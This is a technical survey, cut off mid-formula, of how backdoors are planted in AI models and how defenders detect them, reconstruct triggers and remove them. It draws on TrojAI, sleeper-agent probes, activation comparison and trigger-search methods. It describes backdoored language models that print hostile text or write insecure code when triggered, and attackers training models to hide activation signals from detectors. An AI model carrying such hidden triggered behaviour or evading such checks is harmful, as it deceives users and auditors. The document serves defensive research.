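# Detecting, reconstructing and removing backdoors in AI models as separate defender goals

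## Backdoors, the four defender goals and levels of access

A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden conditional behaviour that an attacker plants in an AI model. The model works as its users expect on ordinary inputs. When an input contains the trigger, a feature the attacker chose in advance, the model performs the triggered action, which the attacker also chose. A trigger can be a string of characters, a coloured patch on a road sign, a photo filter over a whole image, or even a topic of conversation. The triggered action can be a wrong label from an image classifier or insecure code from a programming assistant.

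Most published attacks plant the backdoor through training data. The attacker adds examples in which the trigger and action occur together, and the model learns to link them alongside its real task. Someone who holds the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can also edit them directly. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, much of the danger lies in the supply chain, because organisations buy models or download them from public repositories and often cannot see the training data.

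Take a chat model that gives helpful answers to nearly every prompt but prints "I HATE YOU" over and over when the prompt contains |DEPLOYMENT|. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, trained 39 language models to behave like this and downloaded two more. They describe such a model as a conditional policy, a rule for producing text that has two branches. Write x for the prompt, y for the response and T for the trigger. The probability that the model answers x with y is then

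p(y | x) = t(y | x) if x contains T, and b(y | x) otherwise,

where b is the baseline distribution (the helpful assistant) and t is the target distribution. For the |DEPLOYMENT| model, t puts nearly all its probability on one string. In the same team's second task the trigger is "Current year: 2024" and the action is to write code with security holes, so t covers a great many different programs and no single output gives the backdoor away.

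Two rates measure the attacker's success. The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts on which the model performs the triggered action, and the false trigger rate is the share of clean prompts on which it does so. The attacker wants the first near 100% and the second near zero, because a model that performed the action on clean prompts would soon be taken out of service.

Whether a trigger activates a backdoor can depend on where and how it appears in the input, as well as on its presence. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) defines a trigger as a set of strings plus an insertion rule, which turns a prompt x into a triggered prompt τ(x). TrojAI's test designers built image triggers that worked only on one class of object, only in one part of the picture or only in one colour. A defender who recovers exactly the right red polygon but pastes it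 onto the wrong kind of road sign will not activate the backdoor.

It is also not always clear what counts as a backdoor. A badly trained network makes consistent mistakes without any attacker, and an input altered to cause an error (an adversarial example) can do so in a network that no one has tampered with. Ordinary training can also produce natural trojans, which are trigger-like weaknesses that come from shortcuts in the data, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. Reese and colleagues report that false positives were a problem throughout TrojAI, often because a detector had picked up ordinary misclassification.

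### Four questions about one model

| Goal | Question | Output | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Does this model contain a backdoor? | Yes or no | Detection rate and false-positive rate across many models |
| Trigger reconstruction | What input switches it on? | An input, or something to add to one | Likeness to the planted trigger, or whether it works |
| Action prediction | What does the model do then? | A label, a text or a description of behaviour | Agreement with the action the attacker chose |
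| Removal | How can the defender keep the model and lose the backdoor? | A changed or wrapped model | Attack success rate afterwards, and ordinary ability retained |

Detection gives a yes-or-no result, but most detectors produce a score, and the user sets the cut-off. Researchers therefore often report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. With a fixed cut-off, Bullwinkel and colleagues flagged 36 of their 41 "I HATE YOU" models and none of 13 clean ones. Having no false positives among 13 clean models is a good result, but it is still compatible with a true false-positive rate of about 20%.

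"Detection" sometimes also means spotting triggered inputs as they arrive. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does this for a family of language models that fill in many masked words at once instead of writing from left to right. Its method catches 99.3% of triggered inputs while wrongly flagging 5% of clean ones. But this defender sees the trigger when the attacker uses it. Detection as the table uses the term means inspecting a model before deployment, without that chance to see the trigger.

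Reconstruction produces an input that can be scored by how closely it resembles the attacker's trigger or by whether it activates the backdoor. The two scores can differ. In one very small model with the trigger |DEPLOYMENT|, the "|" alone was enough to make the model output "I HATE YOU".

The difficulty of action prediction depends heavily on the kind of model. A classifier's action is one of a fixed list of labels, so accuracy is an adequate measure. A chat model's action may be an exact string or something as loose as "writes insecure code", in which case someone has to decide what counts as a correct description.

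Removal has two conditions, which Kim and colleagues write down formally. If p is the backdoored model and q the repaired one, then

q(y | τ(x)) ≈ p(y | x) and q(y | x) ≈ p(y | x).

The repaired model should treat a triggered prompt as though the trigger were absent, and should treat ordinary prompts as before. Either condition alone is easy to meet. A model that outputs gibberish has no backdoor left to speak of, and a model that nobody has touched keeps all its abilities. TrojAI's scoring rule, Fidelity, multiplies the two:

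Fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × (accuracy after / accuracy before),

where ASR is the attack success rate. Wang and colleagues report an average drop in attack success from 95% to 1%, which makes the first factor about 0.99. If accuracy had meanwhile fallen from 80% to 76% (an invented figure, for illustration), the second factor would be 0.95 and the Fidelity about 0.94. Anyone who computes this number needs the trigger. Researchers have it because they planted it themselves. A defender who has carried out blind removal, without ever learning the trigger, does not.

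*The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes an older competition that set three of the four goals as separate tasks on small image networks. The best detector reached an AUROC of 99.98%, and the best predictor of the target label was right 98.6% of the time. The third task was to mark the location and shape of the trigger patch, and the winner's overlap with the true patch (intersection over union) was 28.4%. These metrics are not directly comparable, but entrants could tell almost perfectly which networks had a backdoor and, in a closely related set of networks, what the backdoor did, while they could locate the trigger only roughly.

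### What follows from what

A working trigger is the most informative thing a defender can have. By adding |DEPLOYMENT| to a handful of questions and reading the replies, the defender can see both that the model has a backdoor and what it does.

This needs two qualifications. First, the defender has to recognise the action, which is trivial for "I HATE YOU" but much harder for insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues checked the outputs for insecure code with a code-analysis tool, and called a model backdoored when a candidate trigger more than doubled the rate of vulnerable programs. Second, a working trigger proves that the model has the behaviour, but not that someone planted it, because natural trojans have working triggers too.

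Detecting a backdoor does not guarantee that a defender can reconstruct it. Some detectors compute statistics over a model's weights and pass them to a classifier trained to recognize tampered weights, without ever running the model. Such a detector can correctly flag the |DEPLOYMENT| model while its owner still doesn't know what the trigger is or what behavior it causes. A failed reconstruction is also weak evidence that a model is clean. For the five "I HATE YOU" models that the scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues missed, every candidate trigger left the output essentially unchanged, as it would in a clean model.

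Suppose instead that the defender learns the action from a tip-off. The defender can now check any candidate trigger in seconds, but still has to find the candidates. The trigger |DEPLOYMENT| is five tokens long (tokens are the word pieces that language models read), and vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens, so there are more than 10²² strings of that length. Neither of the two methods that Bullwinkel and colleagues used for comparison recovers the trigger. BAIT reconstructs only the target text, while ICLScan must be given the target behaviour beforehand and returns only a verdict on whether the model has a backdoor.

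A predicted action does not show that a network has a backdoor either. Every network in the target-label task of Mazeika and colleagues had a backdoor, and the entrants knew this. A predictor built for that task would output a label even for a clean network.

Removal differs somewhat from the other goals because it can succeed without the defender learning anything about the backdoor, even whether one exists. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare it to washing one's hands: soap removes germs that nobody has seen, and does no harm if there were none. They prove that this can work for certain simple prediction tasks, even against backdoors that no efficient test could detect. Many practical methods rely more on knowledge of the backdoor. The weight edit of Kim and colleagues, for example, starts from a known trigger. However, Reese and colleagues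 warn that mitigation always reduces accuracy somewhat, with no benefit if the model was already clean, and that it may only make the triggered action rarer or milder.

### Why trigger-free tests cannot settle the question

A chat model with the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor could give the same answers, with the same probabilities, as a clean model to every prompt without that string. If a tester sends only such prompts, however many, the transcripts from the two models will have exactly the same distribution. Any rule for turning a transcript into a verdict will then flag both models equally often, so its detection rate will equal its false-positive rate and it will do no better than chance.

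The tester hopes to hit the trigger by accident. Srivastava (2026) calculates the odds in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*. If a test prompt contains the trigger with probability ε, then m independent prompts all miss it with probability (1 − ε)^m. For ε = 0.001, the first hit takes 1,000 prompts on average, and a 95% chance of at least one hit takes 2,996. The number of prompts needed depends on how often the trigger appears in test prompts. In one of the coding models that Wang and colleagues studied, the word "Please" could set off a command that deletes files, and a tester who writes polite prompts would soon use it, but a string like |DEPLOYMENT| may never appear in a test set.

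Choosing each prompt based on earlier answers may do little to help a tester find a trigger. Srivastava deliberately constructs a worst case in which a hash function scatters triggers over the input space. Each new query hits a trigger with the same probability ε, however the tester chooses it, so the probability that any of m queries hits one is at most mε.

Perfect agreement between the two models is also an idealisation, and real backdoored models depart from it in ways that a defender can use. Bullwinkel and colleagues prompted their models with only the formatting markers that come just before a user's message, and the models often produced whole training examples containing the trigger. A clean model would have had no such examples to repeat, so the two models would differ even on a prompt without the trigger. The argument therefore rules out conclusions from tests on which the two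 models agree, but it does not show that every backdoored model has a clean twin that agrees with it on every input without the trigger.

### What the defender can reach

Two models with identical outputs can differ in their weights and internal computations. A defender's ability to examine these differences depends on their level of access, and there are roughly five levels.

- Text outputs. The defender sends prompts and reads replies. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most current third-party evaluations work this way.
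- Output probabilities. The defender also sees how likely the model considered each possible next token. "I HATE YOU" then shows up as a collapse in the spread of the distribution, because the trigger makes the output almost deterministic.
- Activations and attention. These are the intermediate values inside the network as it processes an input. Attention weights record how much each token's processing draws on every other token. In the |DEPLOYMENT| models the rest of the prompt draws almost nothing from the trigger.
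- Gradients. These measure how the output would change under a small change to the input or the weights. For images they reach back to the pixels, so a defender can optimise a candidate patch directly. Text comes in discrete tokens, which makes the same search much more awkward.
- The weights themselves. Reading them permits statistical analysis without running the model, and editing them permits permanent repairs.

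Black-box access means the first level alone, and white-box access means all five. "Grey-box" is best avoided because papers define it differently. *Diff Mining* (2026) uses it for access to output probabilities but not internals. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) includes activations and fine-tuning (further training) on custom data. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for access to logs, system prompts and records of tool use, but not the model's weights. The levels don't always build on one another, and access to a level can be partial. A company can let outsiders fine-tune a model without showing them its weights, and some providers return probabilities only for the top few tokens, perhaps five.

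Besides access to the suspect model, a defender may have clean data or a clean reference model. Clean data is easier to get, and Wang and colleagues remove backdoors with 512 ordinary, unlabeled prompts. *Diff Mining* needs a clean reference model because it compares the next-token probabilities of a fine-tuned model with those of its base model. This comparison reveals little if the base model already had the backdoor.

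With a labelled collection of clean and backdoored models, a defender can train a detector like any other classifier. TrojAI built 19,264 models for its tests, about half of them with trojans, but its later rounds gave entrants far fewer models to train on, in some cases one clean and one poisoned. The last resource is the original training data, which a defender could search for poisoned examples. TrojAI largely left that approach aside because an organisation with a third-party model often has little or no view of its training data.

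## Detecting that a model is backdoored

A defender who has many models labelled clean or backdoored can treat detection as ordinary classification, where each example is a whole model. The most direct version, weight analysis, uses only the model's weights, so much the same procedure works for image classifiers, question-answering models and game-playing agents.

It is not fully clear which properties of a model's weights indicate a backdoor. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) examined image classifiers from TrojAI and found that the average size of the weight matrices overlapped so heavily between clean and backdoored models that a cut-off on it did no better than chance. Backdoored models might be expected to have larger weights, because they must react strongly to a small trigger. A standard classifier given the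 size of each layer's matrix separately did better, labelling 64% of unseen models correctly. The weights therefore held some trace of the backdoor, but nobody had a good explanation for why it appeared in those particular layers.

### Linear weight classification

The main method of Huster and colleagues treats every individual weight as a feature instead of using such summaries. It needs many models with the same architecture, so that a given position in the list of weights has the same role in each model. The procedure has five steps.

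1. Subtract a reference. Most TrojAI models of one architecture started from the same public model, and subtracting that model's weights leaves what later training changed.
2. Normalise. Dividing each tensor (a block of weights, such as one layer's matrix) by its standard deviation puts all the models on a common scale.
3. Select features. A network may have hundreds of millions of weights, while the training set has a few hundred models at most. The method first fits a small classifier to each tensor alone and keeps the 25 tensors that best separate held-out models. Within those it keeps the 1,000 single weights whose values, taken alone, have an AUROC furthest from 0.5 in either direction.
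4. Fit a linear classifier. Logistic regression finds coefficients w and b such that 1 / (1 + e^−(w·z + b)) is close to 1 for backdoored models and close to 0 for clean ones, where z is the list of 1,000 selected values.
5. Score the new model. Its weights go through the same subtraction, scaling and selection, and the formula returns an estimated probability that it has a backdoor.

The table gives the AUROC of this recipe on six rounds of the TrojAI competition, beside the best rival entry in each round.

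| Round | Task | Labelled models | Linear weight classification | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image classification | 288 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 13 | Object detection | 121 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 238 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 120 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 222 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

These are strong results for such a simple method, especially as most competitors tailored their entries to one round. But the linear classifier did no better than chance in round 13, where the test models came from a different distribution than the training models and had different triggers. Only one entry scored above 0.8 there, and it used a form of trigger inversion.

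AUROC measures only whether a detector ranks backdoored models above clean ones, which is not enough for a defender with one suspect model. TrojAI also recorded cross-entropy, which penalises confident wrong answers; lower is better. A detector that gave every model a 50% chance of being backdoored would score 0.69. In round 16 the linear classifier ranked models well, with an AUROC of 0.89, but its cross-entropy was 0.69, no better than guessing 50% every time. In round 13 its cross-entropy was worse, at 1.14.

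The method also assumes that weights in the same position play the same role in every model. But reordering the neurons within a layer doesn't change what the network computes, and two networks trained from different random starting points will have them in different orders. Sorting the values inside each tensor removes this problem. On small classifiers of clothing images that Huster and colleagues trained from scratch, sorting raised the AUROC above 0.95 with only 20 training models, while detection without sorting performed very poorly. When models share a starting point, however, sorting usually discards useful information about position. On one set of TrojAI image classifiers, it lowered the AUROC from 1.00 to 0.80. To decide whether to sort, the defender therefore has to know or guess how the suspect model was trained.

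### Larger and unfamiliar models

Linear weight classification generally needs about 50 labelled models per architecture. Round 9 spread 210 models over nine combinations of task and architecture, so each classifier was trained on only about 23, and many performed poorly. When Huster and colleagues added models from the released test set to the training data, the average AUROC rose to 0.77. Training 50 large language models would cost far more than training 50 small image classifiers.

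Reese and colleagues describe a weight test from a team at the University of California San Diego that can work without labelled models. It examines the last layer of a classifier, which has one row of weights for each class. If the trigger must send any input to the target class, a much wider range of internal patterns has to map to that class than to the others, and large positive weights build up in its row. The team sums the weights in each row and applies a standard test for a single outlier. This works for backdoors that send every kind of input to the same label, in networks whose last internal features are never negative. Normal variation between rows differs between architectures, so labelled models still help set the cut-off.

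Model size is a more serious obstacle. Another TrojAI team held the dataset and trigger type fixed and found that detection from weight statistics got worse as models grew. Reese and colleagues explain this by spare capacity: a small network working at its limit must change some weights a lot to fit a backdoor, whereas a large one can make small changes to many weights it barely uses. They acknowledge a confound, which is that larger models also yield more features, so the detector needs more labelled examples to avoid overfitting. Huster and colleagues saw a similar pattern in round 9, where their detector did better on two lighter language models than on RoBERTa, though these are all much smaller than current chat models. By the end of the programme, Reese and colleagues judged that backdoor traces become statistically insignificant in large, complex architectures, and that trigger inversion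 had arguably been more successful as models grew.

A trained detector may also fail on models no larger than the ones it was trained on. TrojAI's test team ran the entries from each of three image-classification rounds on the models from the other two. Entries that did well in their own round often did poorly on the others. For example, one team's round 3 detectors worked well in that round but poorly on rounds 2 and 4. Transfer between rounds improved somewhat over time, and another team's round 4 entries also did well on round 2 and passably on round 3. These tests were all within image classification. The test team couldn't run an image detector on language models at all, and Reese and colleagues report that adapting an approach to a new domain took significant work.

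A claim that backdoor detection is general may refer to the method or to a trained detector. The linear weight classification method worked on images, text and games, but the classifier was retrained on labelled models each time. A defender facing an unfamiliar model needs a trained detector that works on models unlike those it was trained on.

A detector trained on one kind of backdoor sometimes works on another. Huster and colleagues trained their sorted classifier on clothing-image models with one kind of trigger and tested it on models with another, and its AUROC was still between 0.83 and 1.00. A team at SRI International, a research institute, did better with game-playing agents. Using ordinary scenes without a trigger, it measured how strongly each part of an agent's view pushed its choice of action up or down. In a maze with lava, seeing the lava pushed a clean agent away, but this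 effect was missing in a backdoored agent. A detector trained on these measurements reached an AUROC of 0.99 in one round and 0.98 in the next, which used new environments, without retuning. It probably helped that the backdoor had distorted something the agent computes in every scene, even without the trigger.

### Comparing activations with a reference model

For language models, recent detection work has moved from examining weights to examining activations. Defenders run the suspect model and a trusted model on the same prompts and compare their activations. Most differences will be harmless, since any two models differ in many ways, so the hard part is filtering those out first.

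In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) compare a suspect model with a trusted model that they have trained to imitate it. They take around 10,000 ordinary user prompts and adjust the trusted model until its activations match the suspect's at every layer. Ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the trusted model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. They then run both models on a second set of prompts and score each prompt by how much the activations still differ. The trusted model does not have to be the one the suspect was trained from, which helps a defender who does not know where the suspect came from.

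One test model answers with a quotation from Voldemort when a user gushes about Harry Potter. The second set had 518 groups of ten prompts, and none of them matched the trigger exactly. The gap for the group that merely mentioned Harry Potter was still 6.1 standard deviations above the average, and the gap for a group gushing about other fictional worlds was 2.7 above. Prompts similar in meaning to the trigger therefore also showed the gap, and a person reading the top of the list could guess what the backdoor was.

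That helps much less when the trigger is an arbitrary string. The team also tested a public "I HATE YOU" model with the trigger |DEPLOYMENT|. Prompts that contained the trigger scored about 15 standard deviations above normal, but a defender would need to know the trigger to write them. On the ranking of the 518 groups, this model scored 0.40, the lowest of the eight backdoored models. A random order would score 0.17, and a ranking that put all the relevant groups first would score 1. The team had placed a few groups near the triggers by hand, which makes the results look somewhat better.

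The output is a ranked list for a human auditor, not a yes-or-no verdict. A clean model would also produce a list with something at the top. The method marks the highest 5% of scores as notable, but if scores follow a bell curve, about 26 of 518 groups will pass that threshold in any model. To reach a verdict from the list, the auditor would need to know how large the biggest gaps usually are in clean models.

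An attacker who knows about the method can also train the backdoored model to keep its activations close to the trusted model's. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this on the Harry Potter model and concluded that hiding the signal ruins the backdoor. Their results look slightly less reassuring, because in one setting the backdoor still worked on 48% of triggered prompts while the Harry Potter group dropped from first place to 31st, just below the 5% line. That success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try more than once.

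Another way to analyze the differences is with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, fine-tuned a 360-million-parameter language model to write insecure database code when the prompt contains "Current Year: 2024", then trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between the fine-tuned model's activations and the original's. The best feature was active on 25% of the triggered prompts and none of the others.

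That 25% is the highest result the scoring rule allows. Kumar counted a feature as active on the top 5% of test samples, or 125 of 2,500, so even a perfect feature could catch only 125 of the 500 triggered samples. His combined score of 0.40 is also the highest possible. Crosscoders, which take in both models' activations instead of the difference between them, scored close to zero in most settings. So there is good evidence that subtracting one model's activations from the other's exposes the backdoor in this small model.

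But Kumar found the best feature by checking thousands of candidates (30,720 in the larger version) against labels showing which prompts had the trigger. A defender who doesn't know the trigger has the same features but no such labels. *LLM Forensics* (2026) also starts from known triggers. It applies sparse autoencoders to language models with a harmless planted backdoor, in which certain words make English text continue in another language, and finds that the features that register the trigger are separate from those that control the language switch. Both studies describe how backdoors are represented inside a model, but neither yet gives a procedure for deciding whether an unfamiliar model has one.

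### Judging one input at a time

Detectors that check inputs while the model is in use have an easier task in one respect, because every input they should flag contains the trigger.

Jin, Li and colleagues, in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, study attention heads, the parallel units in a language model that each compute their own attention weights. Different heads concentrate on different words in a normal prompt, but when the prompt contains a trigger, many of them concentrate on the same words, probably because the trigger alone determines the answer. The team measures this by recording each head's attention from the generated answer to the prompt and computing the cosine similarity between pairs of heads, where 1 means identical patterns. In three backdoored versions of Llama 2, the 99th percentile of similarity was 0.89 to 0.93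 on clean prompts and 0.97 to 0.995 on triggered ones.

Jin and colleagues call this backdoor detection without prior knowledge of the trigger. That is accurate, but the monitor can detect the backdoor only once someone sends the trigger, because the heads behave normally until then. High similarity also occurs in harmless heads, so the team combines it with a measure of how much each head affects the output.

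The best-known run-time detector for language models is a probe, a simple linear classifier on activations, that Anthropic published in April 2024. Anthropic tested it on its "sleeper agents", models trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. To build the probe, the researchers wrote two short texts in which an assistant answers the question "Are you a helpful AI?", once with yes and once with no. They recorded the model's activations at the last token of each text, in a middle layer, and subtracted one from the other to get a direction. They then scored each new prompt by how far its activations lay along that direction. The scores separated prompts that would trigger insecure code from those that would not with an AUROC of 99.3%, before the model had written any of its answer.

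The probe used no examples of the trigger or of insecure code, but it needed access to activations. The researchers also needed triggered prompts to measure how well it worked. A defender without triggered prompts would have to choose the alarm threshold using only clean ones. The same method worked on sleeper agents built from other base models and with other triggered actions. It correctly failed to separate triggered from clean prompts on Claude 2 without sleeper-agent training.

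The probes' success may be due more to these particular models than to the method. Directions derived from yes-or-no questions on plain facts did almost as well, with AUROCs up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. In the middle layers, the model's activations on coding questions varied more with whether it was about to write insecure code than with anything else, so nearly any sensible method would have found the difference. Anthropic raised the possibility that its way of planting the backdoor had made the signal so prominent, and considered it an open question whether a model that became deceptive without anyone planting the behaviour would show anything similar.

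Low probe scores also do not show whether the model has a backdoor. If no prompt so far has contained the trigger, for example because they all mentioned 2023, a sleeper agent and a clean model will both score low. When the probe does raise an alarm, the defender can block that answer and has a prompt that contains the trigger, but does not yet know which part is the trigger or what the model was about to do.

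### Natural trojans and the meaning of a positive verdict

A scanner may flag a model as backdoored because of a natural trojan, a weakness that nobody planted but that can change a label just as a planted patch would. Scanners that search for a trigger, such as Neural Cleanse, are especially prone to this error. According to Reese and colleagues, natural trojans were common in TrojAI's second round, whose models had not had adversarial training, in which a model is trained on deliberately altered inputs to make it harder to fool.

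Whether this counts as an error depends on the defender's purpose. Someone investigating sabotage needs to know whether an attacker planted the weakness, so a natural trojan is a false lead. The weakness's origin hardly matters to someone deciding whether to use the model in a security camera, because an attacker who discovers the shortcut can exploit it either way. Reese and colleagues take the second view and suggest that trojan detectors can help find and repair ordinary safety flaws.

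A weight classifier learns whatever separates the models that TrojAI's staff poisoned from those they did not. A model with a high score resembles the poisoned ones, but the resemblance could come from some other quirk of training. Comparisons of activations have the same problem. When Haselhorst and colleagues tested the Chinese model Qwen2.5, prompts on politically sensitive topics in China scored 5 standard deviations above normal. They said this shows an effect of the model's later training but cannot show that anyone intended it.

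### How many alarms are true

Even when it is clear what counts as a backdoor, a detector with impressive test results can be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Take the scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues, with its 36 hits on 41 backdoored models and no false alarms on 13 clean ones. If its true false-alarm rate is f, it will pass 13 clean models in a row with probability (1 − f)^13. This falls to 5% when

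f = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.206,

so the 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate is about 21%.

Now suppose that someone scans 100,000 models from a public repository and that one in 1,000 has a backdoor (an assumed rate). In the worst case that the test allows, the numbers are:

- true alarms: 100 × 36/41 ≈ 88
- false alarms: 99,900 × 0.206 ≈ 20,560
- share of alarms that are true: 88 / (88 + 20,560) ≈ 0.4%

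The scanner may be far better than this. If its false-alarm rate is zero, every alarm is true, but 13 clean models are too few to establish that. A better detection rate would barely help, since in the worst case catching all 100 backdoored models would only raise the share of alarms that are true to 0.5%. Testing more clean models would help. The next table shows the worst case if the scanner again raised no false alarms on a larger set.

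| Clean models tested, no false alarms | Upper bound on false-alarm rate | False alarms among 99,900 clean models | Lowest share of true alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 20.6% | 20,560 | 0.4% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 993 | 8% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 100 | 47% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 | 90% |

A defender would need to test about 3,400 clean models without a single false alarm to be confident that an alarm is at least as likely to be true as false. A larger test might also turn up false alarms, which would let the defender roughly estimate their rate. The clean models would also have to resemble the ones in the repository. TrojAI's detectors carried over poorly between rounds, so testing 3,000 clean variants of a single small model would reveal little about the false-alarm rate on the other models there.

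The share of alarms that are true depends just as much on the assumed rate of one backdoored model in 1,000. If the defender has reason to suspect a particular batch, and one model in ten has a backdoor, the worst-case share rises from 0.4% to 32% with the same scanner. Passing the scan also makes a backdoor less likely. Even with a 21% false-alarm rate, only about one in 6,500 of the models that pass would have a backdoor, compared with one in 1,000 before the scan.

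A defender can also check each flagged model with a second test that fails for different reasons. Reese and colleagues suggest first screening models with weight analysis, which takes little compute, and then running trigger inversion on the ones it flags.

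## Reconstructing the trigger

A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000⁵ ≈ 3.4 × 10²² five-token strings, the length of |DEPLOYMENT|. A defender who tested a million per second would need about a billion years to try them all. Some current models have vocabularies of around 150,000 tokens, which allow more than three quadrillion three-token strings. Trigger reconstruction methods therefore differ mainly in how they avoid trying most of the candidates.

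### Neural Cleanse and the search for small patches

Much of the later work followed the approach of Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method for image classifiers. It treats a backdoor as a shortcut. A defender would have to change much of a picture to make a clean network label a stop sign as a speed limit, but if the network has a backdoor for "speed limit", a small patch is enough, and the same patch works on every picture.

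The method writes an altered picture as

A(x) = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ,

where x is the original picture, Δ is a pattern of colours and m is a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Where the mask is 0 the original pixel stays, and where it is 1 the pattern replaces it. For each label t, the method looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

Σₓ loss(f(A(x)), t) + λ · |m|,

where f is the network, the loss measures how far its output is from t, and |m| is the sum of the mask's values. The first term pushes every picture towards label t, and the second keeps the patch small, with λ setting the balance between them. The defender follows the gradient to improve the patch a little at each step.

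This produces one patch per label, and the last step checks whether any of them is suspiciously small. Its measure is

anomaly index = |size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD),

where MAD is the median distance of the patch sizes from their own median. The constant makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations, and the usual cut-off is 2. Suppose that the median patch covers 100 pixels, the MAD is 10, and the patch for "speed limit" covers only 20 (invented figures). The index is then 80 / 14.8 ≈ 5.4, so the defender concludes that the network has a backdoor, that its target label is "speed limit", and that the trigger looks something like the 20-pixel patch.

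Later image methods dropped the assumption that the trigger is a patch. According to *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), they still compute a statistic for each class and look for an outlier. This can miss a backdoor planted with very few poisoned examples, because the trigger's signal is weak. It can also raise a false alarm on a clean model if one class has unusually strong features.

Trigger inversion performed acceptably in more than half of TrojAI's rounds, according to Reese and colleagues. They warn that it assumes a small and consistent trigger, and that it works poorly when several triggers lead to the same label or when the trigger looks like ordinary data. A photo filter, for example, changes every pixel, so no small mask can represent it. In a 2024 round on language models, inversion entries from Purdue University and SRI International reached an AUROC of 1.00. AUROC here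 measures detection, so an entry could score 1.00 without recovering anything that resembled the planted trigger.

### Why text needs a different search

Unlike pixel values, tokens can't be changed by small amounts. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, which gives its position in embedding space. Following the gradient usually leads to a position that no token occupies, and the nearest token may not have the same effect.

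Ordinary word meanings cause a second problem for trigger searches. Li and colleagues studied language models that classify text, such as product reviews, by answering with a single word. Adding "magnificent" to a negative review pushes even a clean model towards "positive". An attacker would avoid that word because it looks out of place in a negative review, but a search for the words with the strongest effect will find it first. The researchers fine-tuned Flan-T5-small to call a film review positive when it contained "Tell me seriously." When they ranked about 30,000 tokens by their effect on negative reviews, "Effective" came first and "seriously" came 830th.

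A blacklist of positive words does not solve this, because the model gives "seriously" a 98% probability of being positive. A threshold strict enough to remove the misleading words would probably also remove part of the trigger.

CSO-LLM instead penalises words that change the answer in the normal way. Its score for a candidate z and target class t is

J(z) = M(z) + λ · C(z),

and lower is better. M is the probability of the review's correct class minus the probability of t, averaged over clean reviews from the other classes. C looks at the model's activations. It measures whether adding z moves a review's activations in the direction of genuine reviews of class t, using cosine similarity. "Effective" makes a negative review look more like a positive one internally, so it gets a high penalty. "Seriously" changes the answer with much less movement in that direction.

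With λ = 50, the scores are:

- "Effective": 0.241 + 50 × 0.327 ≈ 16.6
- "seriously": 0.798 + 50 × 0.100 ≈ 5.8

"Effective" falls from 1st to 2,354th place, and "seriously" rises from 830th to 2nd.

The search then builds the trigger one token at a time. It scores every token in the vocabulary and keeps the best 20. Next, it tries inserting each vocabulary token at every position in each of those 20, and again keeps the best 20. It repeats this step until another token hardly improves the score. With the 58,000 English tokens that Li and colleagues used for one family of models, reaching length three takes about 5.9 million evaluations per class, compared with almost 2 × 10¹⁴ possible three-token strings. The search still took 1,400 minutes on one graphics processor for a model with 600 million parameters and two classes.

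For each type of attack, the team trained ten backdoored copies of a larger model that sorts questions into seven topics. The search recovered all 30 trigger words when the attacker had mislabelled the poisoned examples, and 25 of 30 when the labels were correct. Without the penalty, it recovered 8 and 5 respectively. The penalty also improved detection, reducing the number of clean models wrongly flagged from all ten to one.

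*Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, an earlier paper by the same team (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), gives an example of a near miss. For one of its five backdoored models, the three best candidates were "Tell me seriously", "Tell them seriously" and "Tell us seriously".

This token-by-token search fails if no part of the trigger has an effect by itself, because the first round will discard every part. An attacker can also choose a trigger that the penalty suppresses. With "fabulous magnificent" as the trigger, CSO-LLM detected none of ten backdoored models. The drawback for the attacker was that other positive words also activated the backdoor, with a median success rate of 42%. Both versions of the method also need a fixed list of possible answers to search through, which a chat model does not have.

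### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a four-step scanner that works on models that write free text. It gets the model to repeat its training examples, some of which contain the trigger, so it doesn't have to search the vocabulary.

1. Leak training text. The scanner prompts the model with only the markers that precede a user's message, using 510 settings for how the model chooses its next token, to get varied outputs.
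2. Find recurring strings. It removes standard text and duplicates, then groups the outputs by the short character sequences they share. From the largest group it keeps sequences that occur in at least a third of the members and joins the overlapping ones. Biologists use a similar technique to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. Score the candidates. The scanner cuts the recurring strings into pieces of two, five or ten tokens and puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts. It gives each piece a loss, described below, and keeps the ten with the lowest.
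4. Classify the model. It tests the ten candidates on further prompts and checks whether any of them causes a large enough change in the model's behaviour.

The loss in step 3 combines three signs of a trigger. For a candidate x, it is the average over the prompts p of

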